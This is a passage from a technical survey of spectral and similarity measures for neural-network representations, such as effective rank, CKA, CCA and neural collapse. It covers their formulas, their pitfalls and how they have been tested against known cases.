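| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 2.0 |

The values never increase down the table, because each row gives weak directions less influence than the row above it. For the second layer, "about 90 directions" and "about 2 directions" both correctly describe the same activations.

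Stable rank and effective rank can also move in opposite directions during training. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, report both for a convolutional network that learned to classify small images. Between the first and the 300th pass through the data, its test accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the average stable rank of its layers rose from 2.2 to 3.0, and their average effective rank fell from 166 to 33. A likely explanation is that the strongest direction became less dominant in many layers while the long tail of weak directions shrank.

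### The slope of the spectrum

Another kind of summary describes how quickly the spectrum decays. If λⱼ is the j-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix (the variance along the j-th direction), a power law has the form

λⱼ ∝ j^(−α).

A power law λⱼ ∝ j^(−α) is a straight line with slope −α on a plot of log λⱼ against log j. The larger α is, the more the variance is concentrated in a few directions. *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (He and Ozay, 2022) treats the exponent as a scale from whitened features, which have equal variance in every direction, to collapsed features, which are the same for every input. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) uses the decay of the spectrum to assess the quality of a representation, and later papers call the exponent itself α-ReQ.

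Power laws are a reasonable starting point because they occur in real data. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites recordings from the visual cortex of mice in which the j-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/j. It also cites similar spectra in image networks.

However, a line can be fitted even to a spectrum that does not follow a power law, and the exponent then depends on which eigenvalues are included. In the layer with one strong direction and a hundred weak ones, a fit to the first two eigenvalues gives α = 6.6, a fit to all 101 gives 0.19, and a fit that leaves out the first gives 0. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) fits only the first ten directions of its measured spectra, because the spectrum drops sharply after about the tenth. Those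 ten explain more than 95% of the variance, so the exponent describes most of the activity but nothing beyond the drop. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law fitted well when a network's outputs used many directions. It failed on collapsed outputs, whose spectrum has a plateau of strong directions that a straight line does not fit, so the exponent is least reliable for the networks in which a researcher would most want to detect a collapse.

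### Singular values or their squares

Papers use the names "effective rank" and "RankMe" for two different calculations. Garrido and colleagues compute the shares from the singular values of the matrix of outputs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name RankMe, but computes the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values.

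Roy and Vetterli's definition applies to any matrix, so it covers both calculations. It uses the singular values when applied to the activation matrix and their squares when applied to the covariance matrix, as in one of Roy and Vetterli's own illustrations. Campbell's theorem supports using the squares if the aim is to count the coefficients that describe a typical activation vector, because the theorem is based on variances. Using the unsquared values makes the result more sensitive to weak directions.

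No formula converts one version into the other without the full spectrum, and the two can disagree about whether the rank rose or fell. Suppose the layer with one strong direction and a hundred weak ones changes during training until it has 25 equally strong directions. Its effective rank falls from 89 to 25 by the singular values, but rises from 20 to 25 by their squares. (The power-law exponent is easier to convert, because squaring the values simply doubles it.)

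*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses a third convention. It mainly studies the weight matrix that turns a language model's final activations into a score for each possible next token, and it divides that matrix's effective rank by the largest value it could have. It reports little correlation between this number and the effective rank of the final activations.

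| Source | What the matrix contains | Values that enter the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | Network outputs for 25,600 images | Singular values |
| Li and colleagues | Activations at the last token of 15,000 texts | Covariance eigenvalues |
| Gowda and Mittal | Activations of every layer | Singular values |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Output weights | Singular values, with the result divided by its maximum |

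An effective rank of 40 in one paper and 80 in another may therefore differ only because the papers use different formulas. Even when the formula is the same, Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same training method, and Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing only models trained under matched settings.

### Centring, inputs and layers

Centring the activations can affect the summary as much as the choice of formula. Without centring, the mean activation vector m of n inputs adds n‖m‖² to the sum of squares, all along the direction of m. In the four-input layer from the start of the report, this lowers the stable rank from 1.25 to 1.04. As the mean grows, the uncentred stable rank approaches 1, however varied the responses around the mean are.

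This matters in practice because many networks use units that never output a negative number, so their average activation is positive. Li and colleagues assume centred activations, whereas *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) defines the covariance without subtracting the mean. Gowda and Mittal don't subtract it in their formulas either, and they list centring as future work. In their image network with 90% accuracy, the lowest stable rank of any layer was 1.05. A large mean could be part of the reason this value is so low, so the value alone doesn't show that the layer responds to different images in nearly the same way.

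An activation matrix with one row for each of n inputs has at most n nonzero singular values, or n − 1 after centring. In their synthetic experiments, Gowda and Mittal trained networks with a basic layer width of 256 units on 32 examples and measured activations on the training data, so no rank estimate could exceed 32.

Even well below the ceiling, a small sample makes the spectrum look steeper than it is, because chance makes some directions appear stronger than others. For example, 768 independent units with normally distributed activations of equal variance have a true participation ratio and stable rank of 768. With 1,000 inputs, standard approximations give a participation ratio of about 434 and a stable rank of about 218. With 10,000 inputs, they give about 713 and 471. Stable rank is underestimated more because it depends on the largest singular value, which chance inflates most.

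Real layers usually need fewer inputs than this extreme case, since their variance is less evenly spread. For outputs with 2,048 dimensions, Garrido and colleagues recovered more than 95% of the final effective rank with 10,000 images. The thresholded rank stabilised with even fewer images, because it depends less on the exact singular values.

When Garrido and colleagues used other datasets instead of the training images, effective rank fell by around 50%, while the thresholded rank barely changed. They suggest that some features are rarer in the new images, which weakens the corresponding directions without removing them.

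For language models, researchers must also choose which tokens to include. Li and colleagues use texts of up to 512 tokens and take only the last token of each, because its activation draws on the whole preceding context and determines the next prediction. Liu and colleagues use every token position, which gives many more rows. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a thousand tokens from one text carry less independent information than the last tokens of a thousand texts. The full set also includes variation between positions within a text, so the two choices measure different things.

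Different layers of one network can give very different values. Gowda and Mittal trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with nine blocks of layers. The average effective rank rose from 57.7 in the first block to 76.9 in the seventh with the usual shortcut connections, which carry activations past each block, but fell from 39.7 to 11.3 without them. They often report the minimum over all layers, which shows the narrowest point in the network but may come from different layers at different checkpoints. Garrido and colleagues measure the output of a projector, an extra module that they discard after training, and use the result to judge the layer before the projector.

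Trends in rank during training appear to be more robust than the rank values themselves. Li and colleagues varied the number of texts, their length, the dataset and the layer, and found the same sequence of falling and rising rank in the language models they studied.

A few units with very large activations can also dominate a summary. Suppose that 768 units are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that every measure starts at 768, and then one unit's activations become 50 times larger. Stable rank falls to 1.3, the participation ratio to 1.7 and effective rank computed from squared singular values to 8.2, but effective rank computed from the singular values themselves falls only to 643. Timkey and van Schijndel, cited by Kulkarni and colleagues, argue that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate calculations of anisotropy, a related measure of how unevenly representations spread over directions.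 Recomputing the summary without the largest units shows whether they caused a change.

### When the directions change but their strengths do not

Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating a matrix or multiplying it by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged. The other summaries are also unchanged, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values. Exchanging two inputs in the four-input layer left its singular values unchanged. Rotating the rows also preserves the singular values, even though it can replace every pattern over the inputs.

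Suppose a layer separates animals from vehicles with strength 10 and daytime from night-time pictures with strength 1. Later it instead separates indoor from outdoor scenes with strength 10 and large from small objects with strength 1, and all four patterns are uncorrelated. The representation has changed completely, but every number in the first column of the table is the same as before. A flat effective-rank curve therefore does not show that a layer has stopped changing.

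Mean CCA, PWCCA, linear CKA and normalised Procrustes similarity would all be 0 for these two checkpoints. But they equal 1 for any layer that has stopped changing, however many directions it uses, and they don't show whether a layer is expanding or contracting. For example, linear CKA is 0.71 whether the day–night pattern grows from strength 1 to strength 10 or shrinks from 10 to 1. Effective rank, computed from the singular values, rises from 1.36 to 2 in the first case and falls from 2 to 1.36 in the second.

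Simple activation statistics can track changes in overall size and the loss of individual units, which most of these measures miss. Researchers can measure overall size as the average length of the rows of the activation matrix. A dead unit outputs zero for every reference input, and a dormant one has an average absolute activation below some small fraction of the layer's average. The share of dormant units depends on that fraction, and a unit that is silent on the reference inputs may still respond to others. Dead units limit the rank, so a layer of 100 units with 40 dead ones has a rank of at most 60. The rank can also collapse without any dead units if all 100 respond in the same way.

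## What theory predicts the measures will show

A falling effective rank or a rising CKA curve is easier to interpret if one knows what ordinary learning looks like. For some simplified networks, one can derive the whole course of training by hand and calculate the measures from it.

The classic case is the deep linear network, which can compute only linear functions no matter how many layers it has. But its training is nonlinear because the weights in each layer affect how fast the others change, and this produces long plateaus broken by sudden improvements.

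### Learning one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of one hidden layer trained on squared error. They assume whitened inputs, whose dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network can learn then lies in the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction with strength s. In a task about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

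For a single mode, let a be the strength of the connection from the input direction to the hidden layer, and b the strength from the hidden layer to the output. Gradient descent with small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t counts passes through the training data and the time constant τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning ends when u = s. Since a grows in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, small weights grow slowly at first, which produces the plateau.

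The solution needs two more assumptions. Different modes must use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, because otherwise they compete, and a must equal b at the start. Saxe and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for small random weights. The two equations then reduce to τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), and with a starting value u₀ the solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

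This S-shaped curve reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1), so a mode ten times as strong gets there in a little over a tenth of the time.

If the hidden layer has fewer units than the task has modes, the network ends up learning only the strongest modes. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, meaning the loss still decreases in some direction.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the curves closely, even though their modes competed. A network with tanh units, whose output flattens out for large inputs, also followed them closely, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement is "likely to be problem dependent".

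### A fall and recovery of rank

Suppose a task has two modes, of strengths 10 and 1, and both start at 0.001. Because a = b, each connection into the hidden layer has strength √u, and with whitened inputs the layer's singular values are proportional to √u. The values in the table come from the formula, not from an experiment, and the effective rank is based on the singular values themselves.

| Time, in units of τ | Learned strength of the two modes | Effective rank | Linear CKA with the final layer | Squared error left |
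|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.774 | 100% |
| 0.46 | 5 and 0.0025 | 1.11 | 0.995 | 26% |
| 0.57 | 9 and 0.0031 | 1.10 | 0.995 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 and 0.0073 | 1.13 | 0.995 | 1% |
| 3.45 | 10 and 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.999 | 0.25% |
| End | 10 and 1 | 1.74 | 1 | 0% |

The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.10 as the strong mode outgrows the weak one, then recovers to 1.74 as the weak one catches up. Researchers also see falls and recoveries in real training runs, including language model pretraining. The linear case shows that this pattern can occur when nothing has gone wrong.

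Most of the recovery comes after the network has removed 99% of its initial error, so someone who stopped training at t = τ would see only the fall. CKA is little help in deciding when to stop, because it reaches 0.995 at 0.46τ, when the network has learned half of the strong mode and almost none of the weak one. A researcher who took that value as a sign that the layer had settled would stop long before the weak mode reaches half its strength at 3.45τ.

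Mean CCA would be 1 throughout training, because the hidden layer contains both patterns from the start and training changes only their strengths, which don't affect CCA. With random starting weights, the directions must first line up. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, for very small starting weights, the singular vectors have already converged while the network is still learning the singular values one after another. A measure of directions alone could therefore level off before most of the learning has happened.

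The size of the dip depends on the task and the starting weights. If both modes start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the effective rank falls only to 1.45, and if the modes have equal strengths, it stays at 2. The dip also looks different depending on the summary used. Stable rank falls from 2 to almost exactly 1 and ends at 1.1, so its recovery is easy to miss. The number of modes with strength above 0.1 rises from 0 to 1 to 2. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows this stepwise rise in a linear network of depth six, where sharp changes in training coincide with increases in the network's numerical rank.

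Accuracy can follow yet another course. In deep linear classifiers that start from vanishingly small weights, *The Accuracy Well* (2026) identifies a stage in which the target organises the predictions before the spectrum concentrates in a few directions. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which output is largest, and the correct output can be the largest while all the outputs are still tiny.

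### When the function changes and the representation does not

The balanced start matters a great deal because, in the equations for a and b, the difference a² − b² stays constant during training. If a mode of strength 1 starts with a = 10 and b = 0, training ends when ab = 1, with b at about 0.1 and a at about 10.0005. The network has then learned the whole mode, but the strength of its hidden layer has changed by only 0.005%.

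Very wide networks behave similarly for a different reason. When the output sums the contributions of N hidden units, each scaled by 1/√N, many tiny changes in the same direction can produce a large change in the output. Each unit's activation has to change only by order 1/√N, or about 1% for 10,000 units. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden activations on any fixed set of inputs stay at their initial values.

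Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime, or lazy training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that an infinitely wide network in this regime can only do kernel regression with the kernel it has at initialisation. It predicts each target from similar training examples, and training does not change which examples count as similar.

In this regime, linear CKA and normalised Procrustes similarity would be close to 1 between any two checkpoints, and effective rank would stay flat. CCA would be 1 in any case, because the units outnumber the reference inputs. On all these measures, a layer that never moved would look like one that settled immediately. Comparing the layer with its untrained state can distinguish the two. In the worked case, the CKA between the first and last checkpoints is 0.774, while in the lazy limit it is 1.

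Whether a network is lazy depends on the scale of its starting weights as well as its width. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes a change from the lazy regime to feature learning as that scale shrinks, and notes that feature-learning networks can learn some functions that lazy ones cannot. The lazy limit is therefore a poor model of a network whose success depends on the features it learns, but it proves that the loss can fall a lot while the similarity curve stays flat.

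### When each class shrinks to a point

At the other extreme, training can change a layer until its activations encode almost nothing except the class labels. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers past the point where they stopped making errors on the training images. They used three types of network and seven datasets with equal numbers of images per class, and recorded the activations of the last layer before the classifier.

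They call what they found neural collapse. It has four parts:

1. The activations for all training images of one class converge on the mean of that class.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class mean.

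The shape in the second part is a simplex, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means is −1/(C − 1). The centred means sum to zero, so they span only C − 1 dimensions.

With ten equally common classes, complete collapse leaves nine nonzero singular values, all equal. Effective rank, stable rank and the participation ratio would then all be 9, regardless of the layer's width. For ImageNet's thousand classes they would be 999, again one less than the number of classes. A low rank at this stage is a sign that the network has fitted its training labels.

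As a layer approaches collapse, the two versions of effective rank can differ widely. Suppose a layer of 512 units has nine class directions, each with singular value 1, and 503 other directions in which images of the same class still differ, each with singular value 0.01. The class directions carry 99.4% of the variance. Effective rank is 9.5 when computed from the squared singular values, but 73 when computed from the singular values themselves. Someone tracking only the second number might wrongly conclude that the layer was far from collapse.

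Similarity measures can miss differences between networks whose layers have fully collapsed. In such a layer, the dot product between two images depends only on whether they belong to the same class, apart from a common scale. Two networks that have collapsed on the same classes therefore have the same table of dot products up to scale, so CKA, normalised Procrustes similarity and all three forms of CCA equal 1. The scores for the training images would be the same even if one network recognised boats by their hulls and the other by the water around them.

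*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear even before the network fits every training image, and then strengthen gradually. The measured degree of collapse also depends on the reference inputs. Papyan and colleagues used the training images, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the test images did not collapse in a standard image classifier. A spectrum computed on held-out images can therefore keep directions that have nearly vanished on the training set.

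Researchers disagree about whether collapse is good for a network. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial changes improved as collapse progressed, but this is a correlation over time in networks whose learning rate they had chosen by final test error. The 2022 paper describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance, both on the original task and after transfer to another. These counterexamples rule out the degree of collapse as a general measure of quality.

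### Where nonlinear networks depart from the linear picture

Most of the newer theory concerns the start of training, when small weights keep a network near the saddle at zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived how long the first plateau lasts in fully connected networks with smooth units and a single output. Its length depends on how many of the first layers start with small weights, not on the total depth. If r layers start at scale ε, the escape time is roughly constant for r = 1, proportional to ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, but 100 times as long with four. In simulations, they fitted one constant for each r at the smallest starting scale, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at other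 scales.

They also found that when the target contains several features, the network starts learning all of them together as it leaves the saddle, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs. A single sudden drop in the loss, with one direction growing in the hidden layers, can therefore involve several features. This departs from the linear theory less than it seems to, because smooth units are almost linear near zero and a linear network with a single output has only one mode to learn. The result covers only the first escape and requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs.

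Bantzis and colleagues derive bounds on the activation spectrum of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. In the direction that leads away from the saddle fastest, deeper layers have activations close to rank one, while the first few layers may have higher rank. They construct a small dataset for which the first weight matrix has rank two and all later ones have rank one. In a linear network, every layer would have rank close to one as it leaves the saddle. The theory thus predicts that rank depends on both layer and training time.

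The bound is too loose for networks of ordinary depth. It limits the share of the sum of squares outside the strongest direction to 8c/(√ℓ − c) at layer ℓ, where c depends on the data and the escape speed. Even with c = 1, it rules nothing out until after layer 81. The bound also applies to uncentred activations, so part of the single strong direction may be the average activation.

Once a nonlinear network has learned its first components, the later ones no longer follow separate curves. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) derives the equations for the nonlinear components and shows that they must include terms from the earlier ones. Networks can still learn in sequence despite this interaction. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) trained a small ReLU network to transform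 random noise into data with several clusters. The network learned the clusters one by one, and the rank of its first weight matrix rose each time. The linear theory predicted this pattern, but the network learned the clusters faster than predicted.

Researchers have also studied how many directions the weights change in during training. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer network with far fewer outputs (K) than input dimensions. They proved a limit on how much each update can change the first-layer weights outside a subspace of about 2K dimensions. The starting weights and the first gradient determine this subspace. The proof requires smooth activation functions, whitened inputs, small orthogonal starting weights and a second layer that does not train. In experiments with 64 input dimensions and four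 outputs, almost all of the change stayed inside the predicted subspace.

The theorem is about weights, but it suggests what an activation spectrum might show. If the units were linear and 8 of 64 directions grew to strength 1 while the other 56 stayed at 0.01, effective rank would fall from 64 to about 11.6, even though the network would not have lost any of its original directions. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the pattern was weaker with ReLU units than with smooth ones, and weaker with the optimisers Adam and Muon than with gradient descent. They did not test transformers, so the result is only a limited guide to language models.

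Their experiments also show that the subspace is useful. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, a network confined to 20 dimensions matched the full network's test accuracy when it started in the predicted subspace, but got stuck at a much worse solution when it started in a random subspace of the same size. Two layers with the same effective rank can therefore differ greatly in how well they support learning.

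Depth also shapes the spectrum before any training. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) study the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input alter the output. In a ReLU network, it is a product of weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. They prove that, with random weights and a set of active units fixed in advance, the ratio of each leading singular value to the one above it shrinks towards zero as layers are added. Strong separation makes the leading directions of partial products line up with those of the whole network. They measured an alignment of 0.26 halfway through a two-layer product and 0.84 halfway through a twenty-layer one (1 is perfect alignment).

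Under further assumptions, the singular values grow almost independently, much as in the linear theory, but the weights need not start balanced. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved these assumptions hold throughout training. In a real ReLU network, the set of active units changes as the weights change.

With whitened inputs and linear units, a layer's activation spectrum has the same shape as the spectrum of the Jacobian from the input to that layer. A deep layer could therefore begin training with a few dominant directions, unlike the hidden layer in the worked case, which began with two equal ones. Its effective rank would then start low and might rise from the first checkpoint, so the linear theory does not predict whether rank will first rise or fall.

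## Tests of the measures on cases with known answers

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows how much a layer has changed, so researchers have nothing to check a similarity curve against. They therefore build cases where they know the right answer, or can at least argue for one. They mix noise into a representation, train the same network twice, delete directions or move a few inputs, and see how each score changes.

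### Shared directions and matching layers

Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on two artificial networks whose representations shared some directions (the signal) and differed in others (the noise). As the noise directions came to outnumber the signal directions, plain mean CCA increasingly underestimated what the networks shared. PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA was in between.

The result depends on the noise being weak, because PWCCA separates signal from noise only by strength. Suppose there are 10 shared directions of strength 10 and 90 unshared directions of strength 1, and each unit carries one direction. Mean CCA is then 0.1 and PWCCA is 0.53. If the unshared directions also had strength 10, PWCCA would fall to 0.1. In a real layer, a weak direction may be noise or something the network has only begun to learn.

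Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that needs no artificial data. If two networks of the same design start from different random weights, each layer in one should be more similar to its counterpart in the other than to any other layer. They trained ten image networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10. For each layer in every pair of networks, they found the most similar layer in the other network and counted how often it was the counterpart. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

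They repeated the test on ten of their translation Transformers, each with 12 encoder sublayers, and recorded the activations at four positions within each sublayer. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

| Measure | Correct matches, image networks | Correct matches, Transformers (range over four positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA (better of two variants) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
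| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, medium bandwidth | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

On the image networks, PWCCA did no better than chance, and SVCCA did poorly at every variance threshold tried. On the Transformers, every measure did much better than chance, and PWCCA outperformed linear CKA at three of the four positions.

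Differences in layer width are a likely reason for the reversal. All the Transformer sublayers have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. In the image networks, the first layer has 16,384 columns if every unit at every image position counts separately, while the last hidden layer has 64. With the 50,000 training images as inputs, a narrow layer would have an expected mean squared canonical correlation of 0.33 with an unrelated layer of 16,384 units, but only 0.001 with one of 64. Chance alone therefore biases the matches towards the widest layers. This would also explain why the unsquared version of mean CCA scored only 1.4%, far worse than guessing.

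Following one layer through training differs from matching layers across networks because the layer keeps its width and each checkpoint develops from the previous one. Matching also requires only that the correct layer score highest. A measure that gave 0.999 for the correct layer and 0.998 for all the others would match every layer correctly, but its curve over a training run would be almost flat. The 99.3% accuracy is therefore a good reason to use CKA to compare differently shaped layers across networks, but it provides little evidence about whether CKA registers the changes that matter within one run.

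### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity).

The specificity test compared five pairs of BERT models, which are Transformers that encode text for use in other tasks. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed. Such models make very similar predictions, so their corresponding layers should be close. PWCCA measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, placing the seventh layer closer to its counterpart than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. Normalised Procrustes distance could make this distinction only for layers four or five steps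 apart.

Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation adds noise to the weak directions, and that this noise passes from layer to layer within a network but differs between networks. If so, much of the noise probably also persists from one checkpoint to the next, and PWCCA's failure matters more for comparing runs than for tracking a single run.

CKA failed the sensitivity test. Ding and colleagues took the 768-unit last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal directions one at a time, starting with the weakest, while training linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two models with different seeds.

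| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The order follows from how much weight each formula gives weak directions. The thresholds also depend on the baseline distance used for comparison. The distance between two seeds is a coarse baseline. Someone following a single run can use a finer one, such as the difference between two measurements of the same checkpoint on different inputs, and CKA would then detect smaller losses. Training is also unlikely to delete all the weak directions of a layer while leaving the strong ones untouched. Still, the test shows that a CKA distance that is small compared with the distance between seeds is not evidence that the layer has kept its information.

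Ding and colleagues also tested the measures on large sets of representations. They took the representation with the best accuracy on a task as the reference and checked whether representations further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy, which is 1 if the two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

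| What varied among the language models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and number of deleted directions | Film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
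| Seeds of both training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance never comes last, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for that consistency. But its average over the six rows is only slightly higher, at 0.580 compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, and a different choice of tasks could change the order.

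The fourth row shows that some of the variation between seeds reflects real differences in what the models do, so a measure with good specificity should not ignore all of it. The row comes from 100 models that performed alike on ordinary test sentences but ranged from 0% to nearly 60% accuracy on the misleading ones. All three measures detected part of that difference using only the ordinary sentences.

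The correlations are close to zero in the last two rows, where the models' accuracies varied less. They were also close to zero for 100 small image networks tested on 19 kinds of corrupted image, such as pictures with added noise or altered contrast, averaging 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.041 for CKA. When models differ only in their seeds, a similarity score on ordinary inputs can therefore be nearly useless for predicting which models will perform well on unusual ones.

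### Changing the score while accuracy stays the same

Deleting weak directions hurts the network but hardly changes CKA. CKA can also change when the network's output does not. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) split the reference inputs into two groups and shifted the activations of one group by the same amount in the same direction. This leaves all distances within each group unchanged. If the weights of the next layer are perpendicular to the shift, the shift has no effect on the rest of the network.

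They proved that as the shift grows, linear CKA between the original and the shifted layer approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √PR,

where ρ is the share of inputs in one group, m is that group's mean activation before the shift (measured from the overall mean), E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the centred activations, and PR is the layer's original participation ratio. The reason is that after a long shift, the gap between the two groups is the only strong direction left. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original layer separated those two groups.

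The group that moves can be a single input. Suppose one of 10,000 inputs moves far away. If its original activation was of average length and the participation ratio was 25, CKA falls towards 1/9,999 × 1 × √25, or about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and shifted those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly to almost zero, although the same linear classifier got more than 90% of the images right before and after the shift. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved a long way.

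They then trained networks to produce CKA values of their choosing. One part of the training objective kept the network's outputs close to the original ones, and the other pushed the CKA scores between its layers toward a target table. They adjusted the balance between the two during training to maintain accuracy. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version in which all layers were highly similar to one another had 85.5%, and a version in which they were as dissimilar as possible had 85.4%. They also produced tables of scores that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracy falling by at most 0.6 percentage points.

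In the version with high similarity, the optimiser had changed the representation in the way the theorem describes. A plot of the last hidden layer showed a cluster of images from a single class far from all the other images.

These networks kept the same accuracy but not necessarily the same behaviour, since two networks with almost the same accuracy can make different mistakes. An optimiser was also used specifically to find them. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such shifts, and that they do not mean to discredit CKA. But the experiments show that accuracy cannot be inferred from a CKA value alone, whether high or low.

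They also compared a network trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA with one another, even though their filters looked completely different and their features were not equally useful for linear probes. One defense of CKA is that even random filters keep much of the arrangement of the original images, which is what CKA compares. Either way, an early layer may have high CKA with its final state before training begins, which is another reason to include the untrained network in a curve over training.

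### When a few inputs dominate

Inputs far from all the others also occur in unmodified networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that very deep or wide image networks contain long runs of consecutive layers with almost identical representations according to linear CKA. This pattern is called block structure because each run appears as a bright square in a chart of the similarities between all pairs of layers. Networks with different seeds all had a block, but the representations inside the blocks were very different from one network to another.

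Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of images. Inside a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Most images lie close to zero along this direction, but a few lie orders of magnitude further out. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. Plain blue rectangles activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs with blue backgrounds did.

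If 1% of the inputs have centred activation vectors 50 times as long as the rest, they supply 96% of the sum of squares. If those vectors also point in the same direction, stable rank is close to 1, and linear CKA between two layers depends almost entirely on whether the same inputs have unusually large activations in both.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the most dominant images. In three training runs of the 164-layer network, the block disappeared completely when they left out the top 10%, and in one of the runs 1% was enough. They also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's strongest direction held more than 20% of the layer's variance. The penalty removed the block without lowering accuracy, which rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The network therefore doesn't need a block to perform well.

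The chart of similarities between layers can look stable while the representations inside a block are still changing. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs, the chart hardly changed after epoch 20. But comparing each checkpoint with the finished network showed that the representations inside the block remained quite unlike their final versions for much of the first half of training. The set of dominant images also kept changing long after the block was clearly visible. An image that was dominant at the end of training lost its large activations in the epochs when the representation moved away from its final form.

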